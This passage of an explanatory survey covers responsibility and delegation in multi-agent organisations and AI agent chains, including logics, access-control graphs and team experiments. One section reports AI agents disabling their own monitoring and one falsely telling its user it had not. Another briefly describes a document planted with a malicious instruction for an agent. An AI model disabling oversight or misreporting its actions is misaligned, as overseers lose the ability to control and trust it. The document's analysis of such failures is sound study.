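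The duty belongs to the role, whoever plays it. If the supervisor retires after step 1, the successor, who never gave the order, gets the task back after step 4. This makes sense for getting the valve open, but it would be unfair to blame the successor for a poor choice of technician. If the post is vacant, the task is on hold until someone fills the post. If the company has abolished the post, as liberalisation abolished the monopolist's role, the task has no role to return to. An organisation that abolishes a post therefore has to decide which role inherits its unfinished delegations.

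### How plans and links determine responsibility

In *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum (2006) define several kinds of responsibility by combining a plan with the links of power, coordination and control. The plan divides a goal into tasks, puts them in order and assigns each to a role. An "untoward event" occurs when a task becomes impossible or less likely to succeed.

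| Kind | Agent i has it if |
|---|---|
| causal responsibility | i does something that necessarily leads to the untoward event, which hadn't happened before |
| causal blameworthiness | the same, and i knows that the action leads to the event |
| task-based responsibility | i plays the role to which the plan allocates the task |
| task-based blameworthiness | the same, and i knows of this responsibility and can do the task |
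| social responsibility | i has task-based responsibility and the untoward event has happened |
| coordinational responsibility | i knows that another agent's task will suffer unless i passes on some information |

"Doing something" includes refraining from an action. The formula for task-based blameworthiness doesn't require a failure, so it applies even to an agent who is doing the job well. We have to add the condition that the untoward event has happened.

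An agent who delegates a task through a power link keeps the task-based responsibility. If the plan allocates the tank to the supervisor and the technician fails to carry out the supervisor's order, the supervisor has the social responsibility, even though the technician may have caused the failure. A control link can also involve a third agent, such as the pumping station's inspector.

In a later version of this account, the delegate does acquire task-based responsibility, and accountability depends on who had the task under the original plan. The formula for accountability also requires that the agent knowingly caused the failure, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who didn't cause it. According to the accompanying explanation, however, the delegator is accountable.

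Royakkers and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an editorial board that has to report the results of its reviews by a deadline. The chair forgets to ask a member to review some papers within a week, and the member doesn't review them. Royakkers and colleagues conclude that the member caused the problem but isn't to blame, because the member didn't know about the task.

Their formula for causal responsibility doesn't quite support this. A lower chance of success counts as an untoward event, so the event happens when the chair forgets to send the request. The member can't then be its cause, because the definition requires that the event hadn't happened before the action that caused it. If we count only the missed deadline as untoward, the member is a cause but the chair isn't, since the definition covers only the action immediately before the event. To identify both as causes, the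 definition would have to cover earlier actions too.

If only the missed deadline counts, nobody on the board is to blame. The member didn't know about the task, the chair isn't a cause, and no kind of blame corresponds to coordinational responsibility. The board can close this gap by listing "ask members for reviews" in the plan as one of the chair's tasks. A chair who knows of this task, can do it and fails to do it is then to blame.

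The definition of causal responsibility must also require that the event was avoidable. Suppose a server is about to crash and will delete every review whatever anyone does. Without this requirement, each member's next action, even making coffee, would count as causing the loss because it "necessarily leads" to it. The later version adds the condition that the event might not have happened if the agent had acted differently.

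Royakkers and colleagues keep the same agents in the same roles throughout a model, so they can't describe a change of supervisor. If the agents in a role can change, as in LAO, social responsibility passes to the new supervisor, even for failures that happened before the appointment. To make the former supervisor answer for those failures, an organisation has to record who held the post when each task was due.

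### Collective obligations and the problem of many hands

It is harder to identify who is responsible when an obligation falls on a whole group. In *Collective Obligations and Agents*, Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2004) ask which member should be held responsible if the group doesn't fulfil its obligation. They approach the question through plans and task allocation, which connect the group's obligation to what each member has to do.

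A group can fail before it has a plan because its members can't agree on who should do what. *Negotiating the distribution of obligations with sanctions among autonomous agents* (2004) treats task allocation as a negotiation and distinguishes violations during the negotiation from violations while agents carry out the task. In either case, individual agents or the whole group may be responsible.

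Even when there is a plan, an agent who fails to meet an obligation is not necessarily to blame. The philosophers Tamminga and Hindriks point out that the agent may have a justification or an excuse. They also distinguish what someone ought to do as an individual from what they ought to do as a member of a group.

If a group fails and every member has an excuse, nobody is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands. It can arise in two ways under the definitions of Royakkers and colleagues.

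Suppose the day engineer and the night engineer are both on site, and either could open the valve, but neither does and the tank runs dry. If an agent causes a failure only when its action or inaction necessarily leads to that failure, neither engineer caused this one, because the other might have opened the valve. If we extend the definition to groups, the pair did cause it, because the tank necessarily runs dry if both do nothing.

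The problem of many hands can also arise because knowledge is divided. Suppose the day engineer knows that the tank is low and the night engineer knows that the automatic supply is off. Either condition alone is harmless, so only someone who knew of both would see the danger. Neither engineer knows enough to be blameworthy, but they would if they talked to each other. A logic for this problem therefore has to represent what a group knows when it pools its information, and who could have informed whom.

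Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016) report in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* that Tiago de Lima, Lambèr Royakkers and Frank Dignum distinguish "forward-looking" responsibility, which is about who has to achieve a task, from "backward-looking" responsibility, which is about who gets the blame. An organisation can assign forward-looking responsibility in advance. If it allocates the valve to the day engineer alone, the engineer will have social responsibility when the tank runs dry. But the engineer may then have to answer for a failure without being to blame for it, for example after an accident on the way to work.

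### Commands to a group

A supervisor can also create joint responsibility by giving an order to several agents at once. Norman and Reed distinguish distributive commands, which everyone has to satisfy ("All of you stand up!"), from collective commands, which only one person needs to satisfy ("Someone shut the door!").

Suppose a manager tells Alice and John to submit their timesheets. Let A mean that Alice's timesheet is in and J that John's is. Norman and Reed use one letter for both timesheets, but this doesn't work because responsibility implies success in their logic. If John's timesheet were missing, Alice couldn't be responsible for both being in, even if she had submitted hers.

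The weaker interpretation of the command, S(Alice, A) ∧ S(John, J), makes each of them responsible only for their own timesheet. In the stronger interpretation, each is also responsible for the other being responsible, so the command includes S(Alice, S(John, J)). If John forgets his timesheet, Alice has done her part under the weaker interpretation but not under the stronger one.

These formulas describe what the manager demanded. They can't directly describe Alice's responsibility for John's failure, because S(Alice, S(John, J)) is false if John's timesheet is missing. We have to compare the demand with what happened to find out who fell short.

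Suppose the manager gives Alice and John a collective command that at least one of them prepare a presentation, P. The simplest formula is S(Alice, P) ∨ S(John, P). Norman and Reed reject it because if nobody prepares the presentation, we can't say that John in particular has failed. They instead make both Alice and John responsible for the truth of the whole "or" sentence.

This has a consequence that they don't mention:

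1. Let B be the sentence "Alice is responsible for P or John is responsible for P". The command is S(Alice, B) ∧ S(John, B).
2. Responsibility implies success, so P follows from B.
3. In this logic, whoever is responsible for something is responsible for everything that follows from it.
4. If Alice and John satisfy the command, both are therefore responsible for P.

If Alice prepares the presentation alone and John does nothing, the presentation is ready but the command isn't satisfied. John could satisfy it without writing any slides, for example by making sure that Alice was doing the work. This suits a manager who wants Alice and John to guard against each other's failure, but not one who doesn't care which of them does the job.

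Norman and Reed also allow commands that set a minimum number of people. If at least two of x, y and z must attend a meeting, x and z may agree to go. If z then falls ill, x and y can work out that they have to attend. The command doesn't specify which two must go, so y can't claim that only x and z were responsible for attending.

In this theory, a group command applies equally to every member it addresses, whatever their rank. If a chief executive tells the heads of department to cut costs by 10%, the command does not address their staff. A head who then tells staff to spend less is giving a new command, so responsibility passes down the organisation through separate acts of delegation.

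### Who acts and who answers

In all these examples, the people who receive the command also have to answer for it. Aldewereld and colleagues distinguish three parties to a norm: those it addresses, those who have to act, and those who have to ensure compliance and can be sanctioned if the norm is violated.

| Norm | Addressed | Have to act | Have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| children under 16 must attend school | the children | the children | their parents |
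| a removal company must move a piano | the company | a specialist subcontractor | the company |
| every child must clean their own table, or the whole class misses its break | the children | each child | the whole class |
| a group's leader must submit its report, or every student in the group fails | the students | the leader | each student |

The duty to carry out a group's task can fall to each member, to a representative or to the group acting together. Responsibility for failure can fall to any of the same three, which gives nine combinations. Acting together requires coordination that members acting individually don't need. For example, reviewers can submit their reviews at different times before a deadline, whereas people lifting a table have to lift it together.

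LAO can express only who is in charge, so it has trouble representing the piano example. If only the subcontractor is in charge, the model doesn't show that the removal company has to answer to the customer. If both are in charge, A25 still applies to the company after the subcontractor has accepted the job. Separating the parties solves this problem, but it also makes punishing a whole class for one dirty table as easy to specify as punishing the child who left it, because the notation describes who will be sanctioned and not whether they deserve it.

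### Long chains of AI agents

A chain of AI agents may include models from several companies, so the delegator often can't see who did the work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for such chains, designed for future systems and markets of agents. They argue that delegating means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up the work. They describe the framework in prose and do not formalise it in a logic.

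Suppose a user asks an assistant, A, for a market report. A gives the calculations to agent B, which gives the currency conversions to agent C. C uses an old exchange rate, and the report is wrong.

Under the framework, an agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions needed for that part. For example, if agent B has access to the whole sales database and delegates the conversion of some rows to agent C, it gives C permission to read only those rows. A separate permission determines what B can grant to others. If C behaves suspiciously, the system can cancel its access immediately.

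Liability follows the contracts between the agents. If A delegates a task to B, and B subcontracts work to C, who gets the figures wrong, A holds B liable because A has no contract with C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C, but it can seek compensation from C. Monitoring also follows the contracts, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A only needs to know whether B's checks are reliable, which a third party can certify.

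Tomašev and colleagues worry that a long enough delegation chain creates an "accountability vacuum", since a user can't be expected to audit the tenth agent in it. They propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. The system also keeps a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which the repaired supervising duty depends on.

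Several of these proposals have counterparts in the logics of delegation, though none matches exactly.

| Proposal | Closest formal counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| pass on only the necessary permissions | transfer of single variables in DCL-PC | in DCL-PC the giver loses control |
| separate permission to grant permissions | DCL-PC with separate rights to reassign | those rights never change |
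| liability passes up the chain | social responsibility in Royakkers and colleagues' account | no compensation between agents |
| signed reports about subcontractors | control and coordination links | agents can pass on only what is true |
| liability firebreaks | a limit on the number of handovers | no option to stop and ask a human |
| penalties for failure | Aldewereld and colleagues' party that can be sanctioned | no account of whether the penalty deters |

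The difference about signed reports matters most in practice. Nobody can send a false report in Grossi and colleagues' logic, but Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to return corrupted data or try to manipulate the AI systems that check their work. The logic can show that A would learn of C's failure if B reported honestly, but not what A should believe if B might be lying.

Norman and Reed's axiom about acting through another also passes responsibility up a chain, but only if B is responsible for C's being responsible for the error. The framework, by contrast, makes B liable even if B couldn't have prevented the mistake. This rule is simpler to apply because A doesn't have to find out what happened between B and C, and it gives B a reason to choose subcontractors carefully.

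The framework also separates who is liable from who finishes the work. Under the supervising duty, a failed task returns to the role that delegated it, but the framework lets a contract name a backup agent that takes over automatically. C's work may then pass to another agent while B remains liable to A. If the failure is critical and irreversible, the system should stop the task or refer it to a human, because trying again could do further damage.

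### Can a model be accountable?

Aldewereld and colleagues define the responsible party as one that can be sanctioned, which leads to an objection to holding AI agents accountable. A model that shuts down after one task has no savings or career to lose. If accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, B isn't accountable for the market report, whatever the terms of its contract.

Tomašev and colleagues' framework penalises agents that fail. An agent deposits a bond before starting a task and forfeits the bond if a panel finds that the agent failed. An agent that abandons a task may have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. Failures also damage an agent's reputation, so it gets less work in future and can lose permissions.

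These penalties work best on the agent's owner, who provides the bond, loses the income, and can respond by improving the agent or withdrawing it. The model itself responds only if its choices take the loss into account, which the contract can't ensure. Reputation is also weak because it belongs to an identity and not to a particular model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one adversary can create many identities to manipulate reputation systems. If a developer replaces the model behind an identity, the new model also inherits a reputation it didn't earn, much as a new supervisor inherits the old one's failures.

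Aldewereld and colleagues' distinction between acting and answering suggests that a company or a person can answer for a model, as parents answer for their children's attendance at school. The model itself then doesn't need to be open to sanctions. But whoever answers for the model must have some control over it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control over the outcome are there only to absorb the liability. The amended definition of task-based blameworthiness gives a test for this. Someone who approves a model's work is to blame for a failure only if they knew that checking it was their task and were able to do it. Their ability to check is doubtful if they had only a few seconds for each of several hundred decisions.

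The objection also doesn't apply to most of Royakkers and colleagues' definitions, because they don't mention sanctions. An investigator can establish that the plan assigned C the conversions, that C had the current exchange rate, and that C's mistake made the report wrong. These findings justify taking away C's permissions, which protects the next user whether or not it punishes C. They don't determine who should compensate the user who relied on the report. That user can be compensated only if the chain of contracts leads to a person or company that can pay.

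## Can a specification be checked by machine and enforced?

An inquiry into a failed delegation comes too late for the user who relied on the result. A formal specification can also help beforehand, because a computer can process it in three ways:

- It can prove that every organisation that fits the specification has some property.
- It can check that one particular model has the property.
- It can enforce the specification, by making the agents in a running system keep to it or by detecting when they don't.

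Suppose a water company requires that, whenever the valve is shut, someone is responsible for opening it. A proof would cover every pumping station the company could build to its specification, while a model check would cover a description of one station. Neither would stop a technician from ignoring the job.

### What a computer can prove

A program that searches for proofs usually starts from axioms, and it can prove false sentences if those axioms are unsound. It can also miss true sentences if the axioms are incomplete, so the developer can't tell from a failed search whether a sentence is true.

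Dignum and Dignum give LAO 27 numbered axioms and nine rules for replacing a sentence with an equivalent one, but they don't claim the list is complete. Some of the axioms are false under LAO's definitions, and a program that reasoned from the whole list could prove that no agent ever attempts anything.

Because LAO has a finite set of facts, a program could in principle go through the possible models one by one instead of using axioms. But even three facts allow eight worlds and 64 transitions between them, which gives up to 2⁶⁴ sets of transitions (about 18 billion billion), not counting the ways to label the transitions with agents.

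More is known about DCL-PC, in which agents give one another control of variables. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that its axioms are sound and complete. They also establish the computational complexity of model checking, which is deciding whether a formula is true in a given model, and of satisfiability, which is deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model. Because the axioms are sound and complete, a formula is provable exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so a method for deciding satisfiability also decides provability.

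Both problems are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if we can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. The known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Memory is less of an obstacle than time. With four agents and eight variables, each of which is true or false and belongs to one agent, there are 2⁸ × 4⁸ = 16,777,216 possible situations, and each further variable multiplies that number by eight. A program needs only 24 bits to store the situation it is examining, but it may have to examine a great many. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that transfers do not cause this difficulty, since both problems were already PSPACE-complete for CL-PC, which has no transfers.

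In stit logics, the difficulty of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable depends on the number of agents. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) reports a result by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard that the problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For the hardest problems in NEXPTIME, even this check takes exponential time.

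| Logic | Complete axioms or proof rules | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LAO | not claimed | left for a separate paper |
| DCL-PC | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| stit, one agent | yes | NP-complete |
| stit, several agents | yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| stit with obligations (Lyon and van Berkel) | yes | decidable by proof search |

Lyon and van Berkel's own contribution is a procedure for a stit logic with obligations. It takes any formula and returns either a proof or a counter-model, which is a situation in which the formula is false. To make sure that the search always ends, the procedure detects when it has started to go round in a loop. Lyon and van Berkel apply it to three tasks:

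- Duty checking determines what an agent ought to do, given some rules and facts. It could establish whether a low tank obliges the technician to open the valve.
- Compliance checking determines whether a choice that the agent is considering, such as waiting, is consistent with its obligations.
- Joint fulfilment checking determines whether the agent can still meet all its obligations together. A company that has to fill a pipeline and also keep capacity free in it cannot.

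The agent's owner can inspect the proof or counter-model to see the reason for the answer. But the logic describes choices at a single moment and has operators only for individual agents, so it can't settle whether a department will finish a job by Friday. Lyon and van Berkel also concede that such methods may not suit agents that must decide quickly. An earlier program by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas handles time by combining a similar logic with CTL\*, but it only checks whether an obligation holds in a given model.

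### A small model checked by hand

Suppose a pumping station follows the repaired supervising duty, under which a task returns to the supervisor if the technician tries it and fails. The designer wants to know whether the valve will eventually open. If p means that the valve is open, the formula to check is ◇p. The model has three worlds:

- in w₀ the valve is shut and the supervisor is in charge of opening it;
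- in w₁ the valve is shut and the technician is in charge of opening it;
- in w₂ the valve is open.

In w₀, the supervisor delegates the task, which leads to w₁. In w₁, the technician either succeeds, which leads to w₂, or fails, which leads back to w₀. State w₂ leads only to itself.

We can easily check the company's requirement that someone is in charge whenever the valve is shut. Let s mean that the supervisor is in charge and t mean that the technician is. The formula AG(¬p → (s ∨ t)) is true at w₀ because s is true in w₀, t is true in w₁, and the valve is open in w₂.

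Checking ◇p takes more work, because it concerns whole paths. A program can do it by marking worlds:

1. Mark every world in which p is true.
2. Mark every world from which all transitions lead to marked worlds.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Step 1 marks w₂. Step 2 marks no more worlds, because one of the transitions from w₁ leads to w₀, and the only transition from w₀ leads to w₁. The formula is therefore false at w₀. The unmarked worlds also provide a counterexample, in which the technician fails and the supervisor delegates the task again, forever.

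The designer could require the supervisor to open the valve in person after a failure. This adds a fourth world, w₃, in which the valve is shut, the supervisor is in charge and the technician has failed. A failure now leads from w₁ to w₃, and the only transition from w₃ leads to w₂. The program marks w₂, w₃, w₁ and w₀, in that order, so ◇p is true at w₀.

The worlds w₀ and w₃ differ only in the record of the failure, so in LAO the designer has to add that record as a fact.

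The first design is also a counterexample to the general claim that every station with a supervising duty eventually opens its valve. The second design succeeds, but that doesn't prove anything about other stations. Even for this station, the result depends on the assumption that the supervisor's own attempt can't fail.

A program can check most of LAO's own operators in the same way, by looking at the labels on the transitions. Capability is harder to check. Under the original definition, the program may need a general proof method for LAO, but under the repaired one it can check capability world by world.

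### Who applies the rules?

A sound design doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will turn up after a failure. Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum's *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination* classifies ways of getting agents to follow a specification by two distinctions. The first is whether agents reason about the organisation themselves or leave this to middleware, software that sits between them and the organisation. The second is whether agents may deviate from the specification.

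| | Restricted: agents want to achieve the organisation's objectives | Regulated: agents may have other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware reasons | it gives each agent its tasks step by step | it also monitors the agents and penalises violations |
| Agents reason | they decide what to do, what to delegate and whom to inform | they also monitor and penalise one another |

Their example is a fight between football fans, with police officers to stop it and medics to rescue the injured. Fans of each side block medics who try to reach the other side's injured, and only the police can move them. The specification divides the work into landmarks, which are results that agents have to reach in a given order. A medic that reasons about the organisation proceeds as follows:

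1. It works out that its role is responsible for locating the injured and that this landmark is now due.
2. It adopts the landmark as a goal and tells the other medics which places it has searched.
3. When it has searched everywhere, it informs the other agents involved, and rescuing the injured becomes due.
4. If fans block its way, it can delegate their removal to a police officer, because its role depends on the police for that. The officer should tell the medic when the way is clear.

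Jensen and colleagues program parts of this reasoning in GOAL, a language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals. The same code can run inside each medic or in a middleware agent that reasons for all of them. Middleware has an overall view, so it can send the nearest medic to each injured fan, but it may not know that a medic is unwilling to enter the middle of the fight. A medic that reasons for itself can take its own unwillingness into account, but then nobody may rescue the people there. Jensen and colleagues deal only with restricted systems and leave agents with other priorities for later work.

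They drew the specification in OperettA, a tool for designing and analysing organisations in the OperA framework. An OperA model describes roles and their dependencies, norms, the scenes in which agents interact, and the language agents use to communicate. Dignum and Dignum name LAO as OperettA's formal basis, but LAO has no account of workflow, which includes landmarks. The temporal operators can partly fill this gap. For example, A(¬stopped U located) means that the fight will be located and won't be stopped before then.

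S-MOISE+ is middleware for organisations specified in MOISE+. It keeps the organisation consistent and prevents agents from taking organisational actions that the specification prohibits. ORA4MAS replaces the middleware with artifacts, which are shared objects that agents can use for organisational actions such as taking up a role. Agents decide whether to use the artifacts, so they keep more autonomy. JaCaMo combines the Jason language for programming agents, the CArtAgO framework for building artifacts, and Moise for specifying the organisation.

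Developers of language-model teams have the same choice. They can put the specification in each model's instructions, which makes the models reason about the organisation but relies on them to follow it. Or they can put software between the models and their tools, which can block a request even when a model doesn't follow its instructions.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes several recent systems that use outside software. A compiler by Palumbo and colleagues builds rules about data into the agents' programs, and a system by Wang and colleagues monitors where each delegation came from. In Sumanth Potti's *Intent-Based Access Control*, a language model translates the user's request into permissions for particular tools, and ordinary software then applies them. The software can't correct a mistranslation, so if the model reads too much into the request, the agent receives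 too much permission.

### From "speaks for" to limited delegation

Permissions are the part of a specification that software can enforce most directly, because a file store or a valve controller can simply refuse a request. Logics of access control have represented delegated permissions since the early 1990s. Their central relation is "speaks for". If A speaks for B, then whatever A says counts as something B has said. A valve controller could use it as follows:

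1. The controller opens the valve if the water company says so.
2. The company has signed a credential that makes the technician speak for it.
3. The technician says that the valve should open.
4. The company therefore counts as having said so, and the controller opens the valve.

The controller decides on a request by searching for a proof like this one. The simplest form of the relation is too permissive, because the technician could commit the company to anything. Later logics therefore let the delegator add constraints.

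Many web services use a different method, the OAuth standard, in which a user gives an application a token listing what the application may do. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei argue that tokens suit AI agents badly, because a token's contents can't be updated when circumstances change, and agents that delegate to other agents need tokens nested inside other tokens. They instead keep all delegations in a graph, which software checks at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation.

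| Type | Limit on the delegate | How the graph represents it |
|---|---|---|
| full | none | a plain link from delegator to delegate |
| scoped | only some actions or resources | the delegate's sessions belong to a scope |
| conditional | only in some circumstances, such as inside the company's network | a condition on the link |
| temporal | only for some time | an expiry time on the link |
| depth-bounded | at most K onward delegations | a separate relation for each length of chain |
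| group | only with the approval of n out of m people | a check before the link enters the graph |

With K = 0, the delegate can't pass the permission on, and with K = 1 it can pass it on once. Ibrahim and Li only sketch the depth-bounded and group types. In their sketch of group delegation, the software checks for approval only when it creates the link, so if an approver later withdraws approval, the link remains until someone removes it.

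The core of the framework is a rule about when an agent may use a resource. An agent may view a document if both of these conditions hold:

- a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a human who may view the document;
- the agent has an active session in the document's scope or in a wider scope that contains it.

Suppose Alice is allowed to view the design document of a project in the web department. She delegates to an agent called Planner until midnight, and Planner delegates to another agent, DocReader, which has a session in the web department's scope. DocReader is then allowed to view the document. It loses this permission at midnight, or earlier if its session ends or someone revokes either delegation.

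Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their rules give an agent access, some human has the same permission, a valid chain runs from that human to the agent, and a suitable session exists. They also prove that adding the rules to a company's existing permissions leaves every human's access unchanged. Both proofs hold for every system that meets their conditions, but they matter for a running system only if each request goes through software that applies the rules.

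### Does scope shrink along the chain?

Ibrahim and Li want each delegation in a chain to be narrower than the one before. Their rule doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the last agent's session. Suppose Planner's session is scoped to the web department but DocReader's is scoped to the whole company. DocReader may then view any company document that Alice may view, including financial records that Planner can't see. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to each system's designer, who would have to prevent this.

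A general repair is to require every agent on the chain to have a session that covers the document. Scope then can't grow:

1. Suppose DocReader may view a document through a chain that runs from Alice to Planner to DocReader.
2. By the repaired rule, Planner has a session that covers the document.
3. The first part of the chain, from Alice to Planner, is itself a valid chain.
4. Planner may therefore view the document too.

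The same argument works for a chain of any length.

A second difficulty is that Ibrahim and Li's core rules use one kind of link for both reading and writing. If Alice may write to the code repository and DocReader has a session in the repository's scope, DocReader may write to it as well. Ibrahim and Li describe a document that contains a malicious instruction to copy the project's code into the live system, and they argue that DocReader can't obey the instruction because it has only a delegation to read. To get this result, the designer has to add a condition that makes the link valid only for requests to read.

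The rule also requires only that some human could have authorised the access, not that the agent is working for that human. If Alice and Bob both delegate to Planner, Planner can view Alice's documents while doing a task for Bob. The software could prevent this by requiring each request to name the person the agent is working for, and accepting only chains that start from that person. The records would then show whose task the agent was doing, which would make them more useful after a failure.

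### Speed and revocation

Ibrahim and Li tested how much their rules slow down permission checks. They used artificial data in the style of Google Drive and Slack and ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 cases. The table gives the smallest and largest case of each kind. A ratio of 1.30 means a check took 30% longer with the added rules.

| Case | Relations with the added rules | Ratio of median check times | Ratio of mean check times |
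|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, smallest | about 150 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Drive, largest | about 786,000 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Slack, smallest | about 120 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Slack, largest | about 387,000 | 1.22 | 2.16 |

Even in the largest case, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The means rose more than the medians because a minority of checks became much slower. The baseline runs contained only checks, but with the added rules a fifth of the operations were changes to the graph, such as new delegations, which may account for some of the difference. The chains were short, with at most two onward delegations, and no AI agents took part. The experiment shows that the checks are fast enough for ordinary use, but not how much misuse they would prevent.

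Keeping delegations in a graph makes revocation simple. If Alice removes her link to Planner, DocReader no longer has access through her when it makes its next request, and Alice doesn't need to know that DocReader exists. But if Bob has also delegated to Planner and may view the same document, Planner and DocReader keep their access to it. Revocation also can't recover anything an agent has already copied.

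To revoke an agent's permissions, an organisation must also be able to tell which agent it is dealing with. This is difficult when anyone can copy a program or replace the model behind an account. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four parts:

- a fingerprint computed from the model;
- a record of how the agent behaves over time;
- a cryptographic identifier, which the agent proves is its own by signing with a secret key;
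- a delegation, valid for a limited time, that ties the agent's actions to a responsible human.

The first two parts are meant to stop a new model from inheriting an old one's reputation. If someone swaps the model but keeps the key, the agent's behaviour should no longer match the registered fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues don't assume special hardware that could prove which model is running, so detection depends on the new model behaving differently enough from the old one. With the time limit, a delegation lapses even if everyone forgets to revoke it.

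### When an agent misreads its instructions

A permission check compares a request with a list of permissions. It can't determine whether the agent has understood what its user wants. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which this limit mattered. In both, an agent doing routine programming work considered whether to preserve the safeguards that monitored it, but took its ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

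OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable, and is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

One way a permission check can fail is that the agent has more permission than its task needs. An agent that may change any part of a program may also change the part that reports to a monitor, and each change will pass the check. A designer can look for this fault in advance using DCL-PC. Let m mean that monitoring is on. Then □ₐm means that m stays true however agent a sets the variables it controls. This holds exactly when m is true and some other agent controls it. The designer must also make sure that nobody can give control of m to a. The result is reliable only if the model includes every indirect way the agent could affect its monitoring.

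The second problem remains even with narrow permissions, because an agent can do the wrong thing with a permission it needs. A programming agent must be able to delete code, and no list of permissions can specify in advance which deletions its user would approve of. An agent with permission to report to its user can also send a false report. A log that the agent can't alter would let the user compare the report with what the agent did.

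Written requirements to ask first can cover some of these cases, provided that somebody tests whether models follow them. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum post from July 2026, applies the standards of verification and validation, the engineering discipline of testing systems against their requirements, to earlier failures. The post points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already required the model to ask the user before an irreversible action, and that the existing evaluations had missed the failure. The public incident report never mentioned the requirement. According to the post, this combination is a classic warning sign in safety-critical engineering that the process itself has failed.

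## Do hierarchies and networks of AI agents behave as the theory suggests?

Experiments can test the theory's claims about organisational form, as well as whether a model follows its written requirements. According to the theory, a hierarchy distributes tasks efficiently but breaks down when a manager fails or the task changes, while a network adapts better but needs more communication. Burns and Stalker based their version of these claims on case studies, and Grossi and colleagues based theirs on informal reasoning. With language models, researchers can rerun the same team under a different structure.

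### Before language models

Thomas Malone's *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (1987) derived a similar trade-off mathematically. It compared two kinds of hierarchy with two kinds of market by their production costs, coordination costs and vulnerability to failures. Decentralised markets, in which buyers deal directly with suppliers, had the highest coordination costs and the lowest vulnerability.

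In *Multiagent Metareasoning through Organizational Design* (2014), Jason Sleight and Edmund Durfee study agents that choose actions by calculating expected rewards, such as simulated firefighters on a grid. They treat an organisation as a set of changes to each agent's own decision problem. For example, a firefighter may leave distant fires out of its calculations because they belong to a colleague. A program builds the organisation one change at a time, weighing each change's effect on the team's results against the reasoning it saves. Their experiments showed that the program could design organisations with the desired balance between the two. But no firefighter gives another orders, so the experiments concern how a task is divided, not how hierarchies and networks differ.

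Language models have changed the computation that coordination requires. A narrower role saves a simulated firefighter some calculation, whereas a team of language models has to coordinate in words, and every message takes computation to write and read.

### Four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled study so far. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team normally had three agents, and two of the team designs added an orchestrator. The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

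Kim and colleagues define the designs mainly by who sends messages to whom. Their descriptions also show, less explicitly, who holds the overall objective and who can delegate.

| Design | Holds the overall objective | Can delegate | Exchange messages | Type under the repaired definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centralised | the orchestrator | the orchestrator | the orchestrator and each worker | flat hierarchy |
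| hybrid | the orchestrator | the orchestrator | the same, and some workers with each other | flat hierarchy |
| decentralised | every agent | nobody | every pair | neither |
| independent | every agent | nobody | nobody | neither |

The decentralised agents debate for three rounds, then agree on an answer. They can try to persuade one another but can't assign work, so they have coordination links without power. In the independent design, a final step only joins the agents' answers. LAO's original definition would count even this independent team as a network, because every role can make demands on itself.

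Whether the centralised team was a hierarchy is also slightly uncertain. Its orchestrator splits up the task, but the experiment used the same task prompts across designs. If each worker received the whole problem and was answerable for solving it, the team was not a hierarchy under the repaired definition.

The table gives the average share of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
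|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | questions for a junior analyst | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on many web pages | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench | office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| PlanCraft | making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

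On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the single agent completed 34% of the command-line tasks, the independent team 35% and the centralised team 28%.

The task mattered far more than whether the team was centralised or decentralised. The two kinds of team were within five percentage points of each other on all five benchmarks in the table. Both beat the single agent by more than 25 points on the finance questions, but lost to it by more than 20 in Minecraft.

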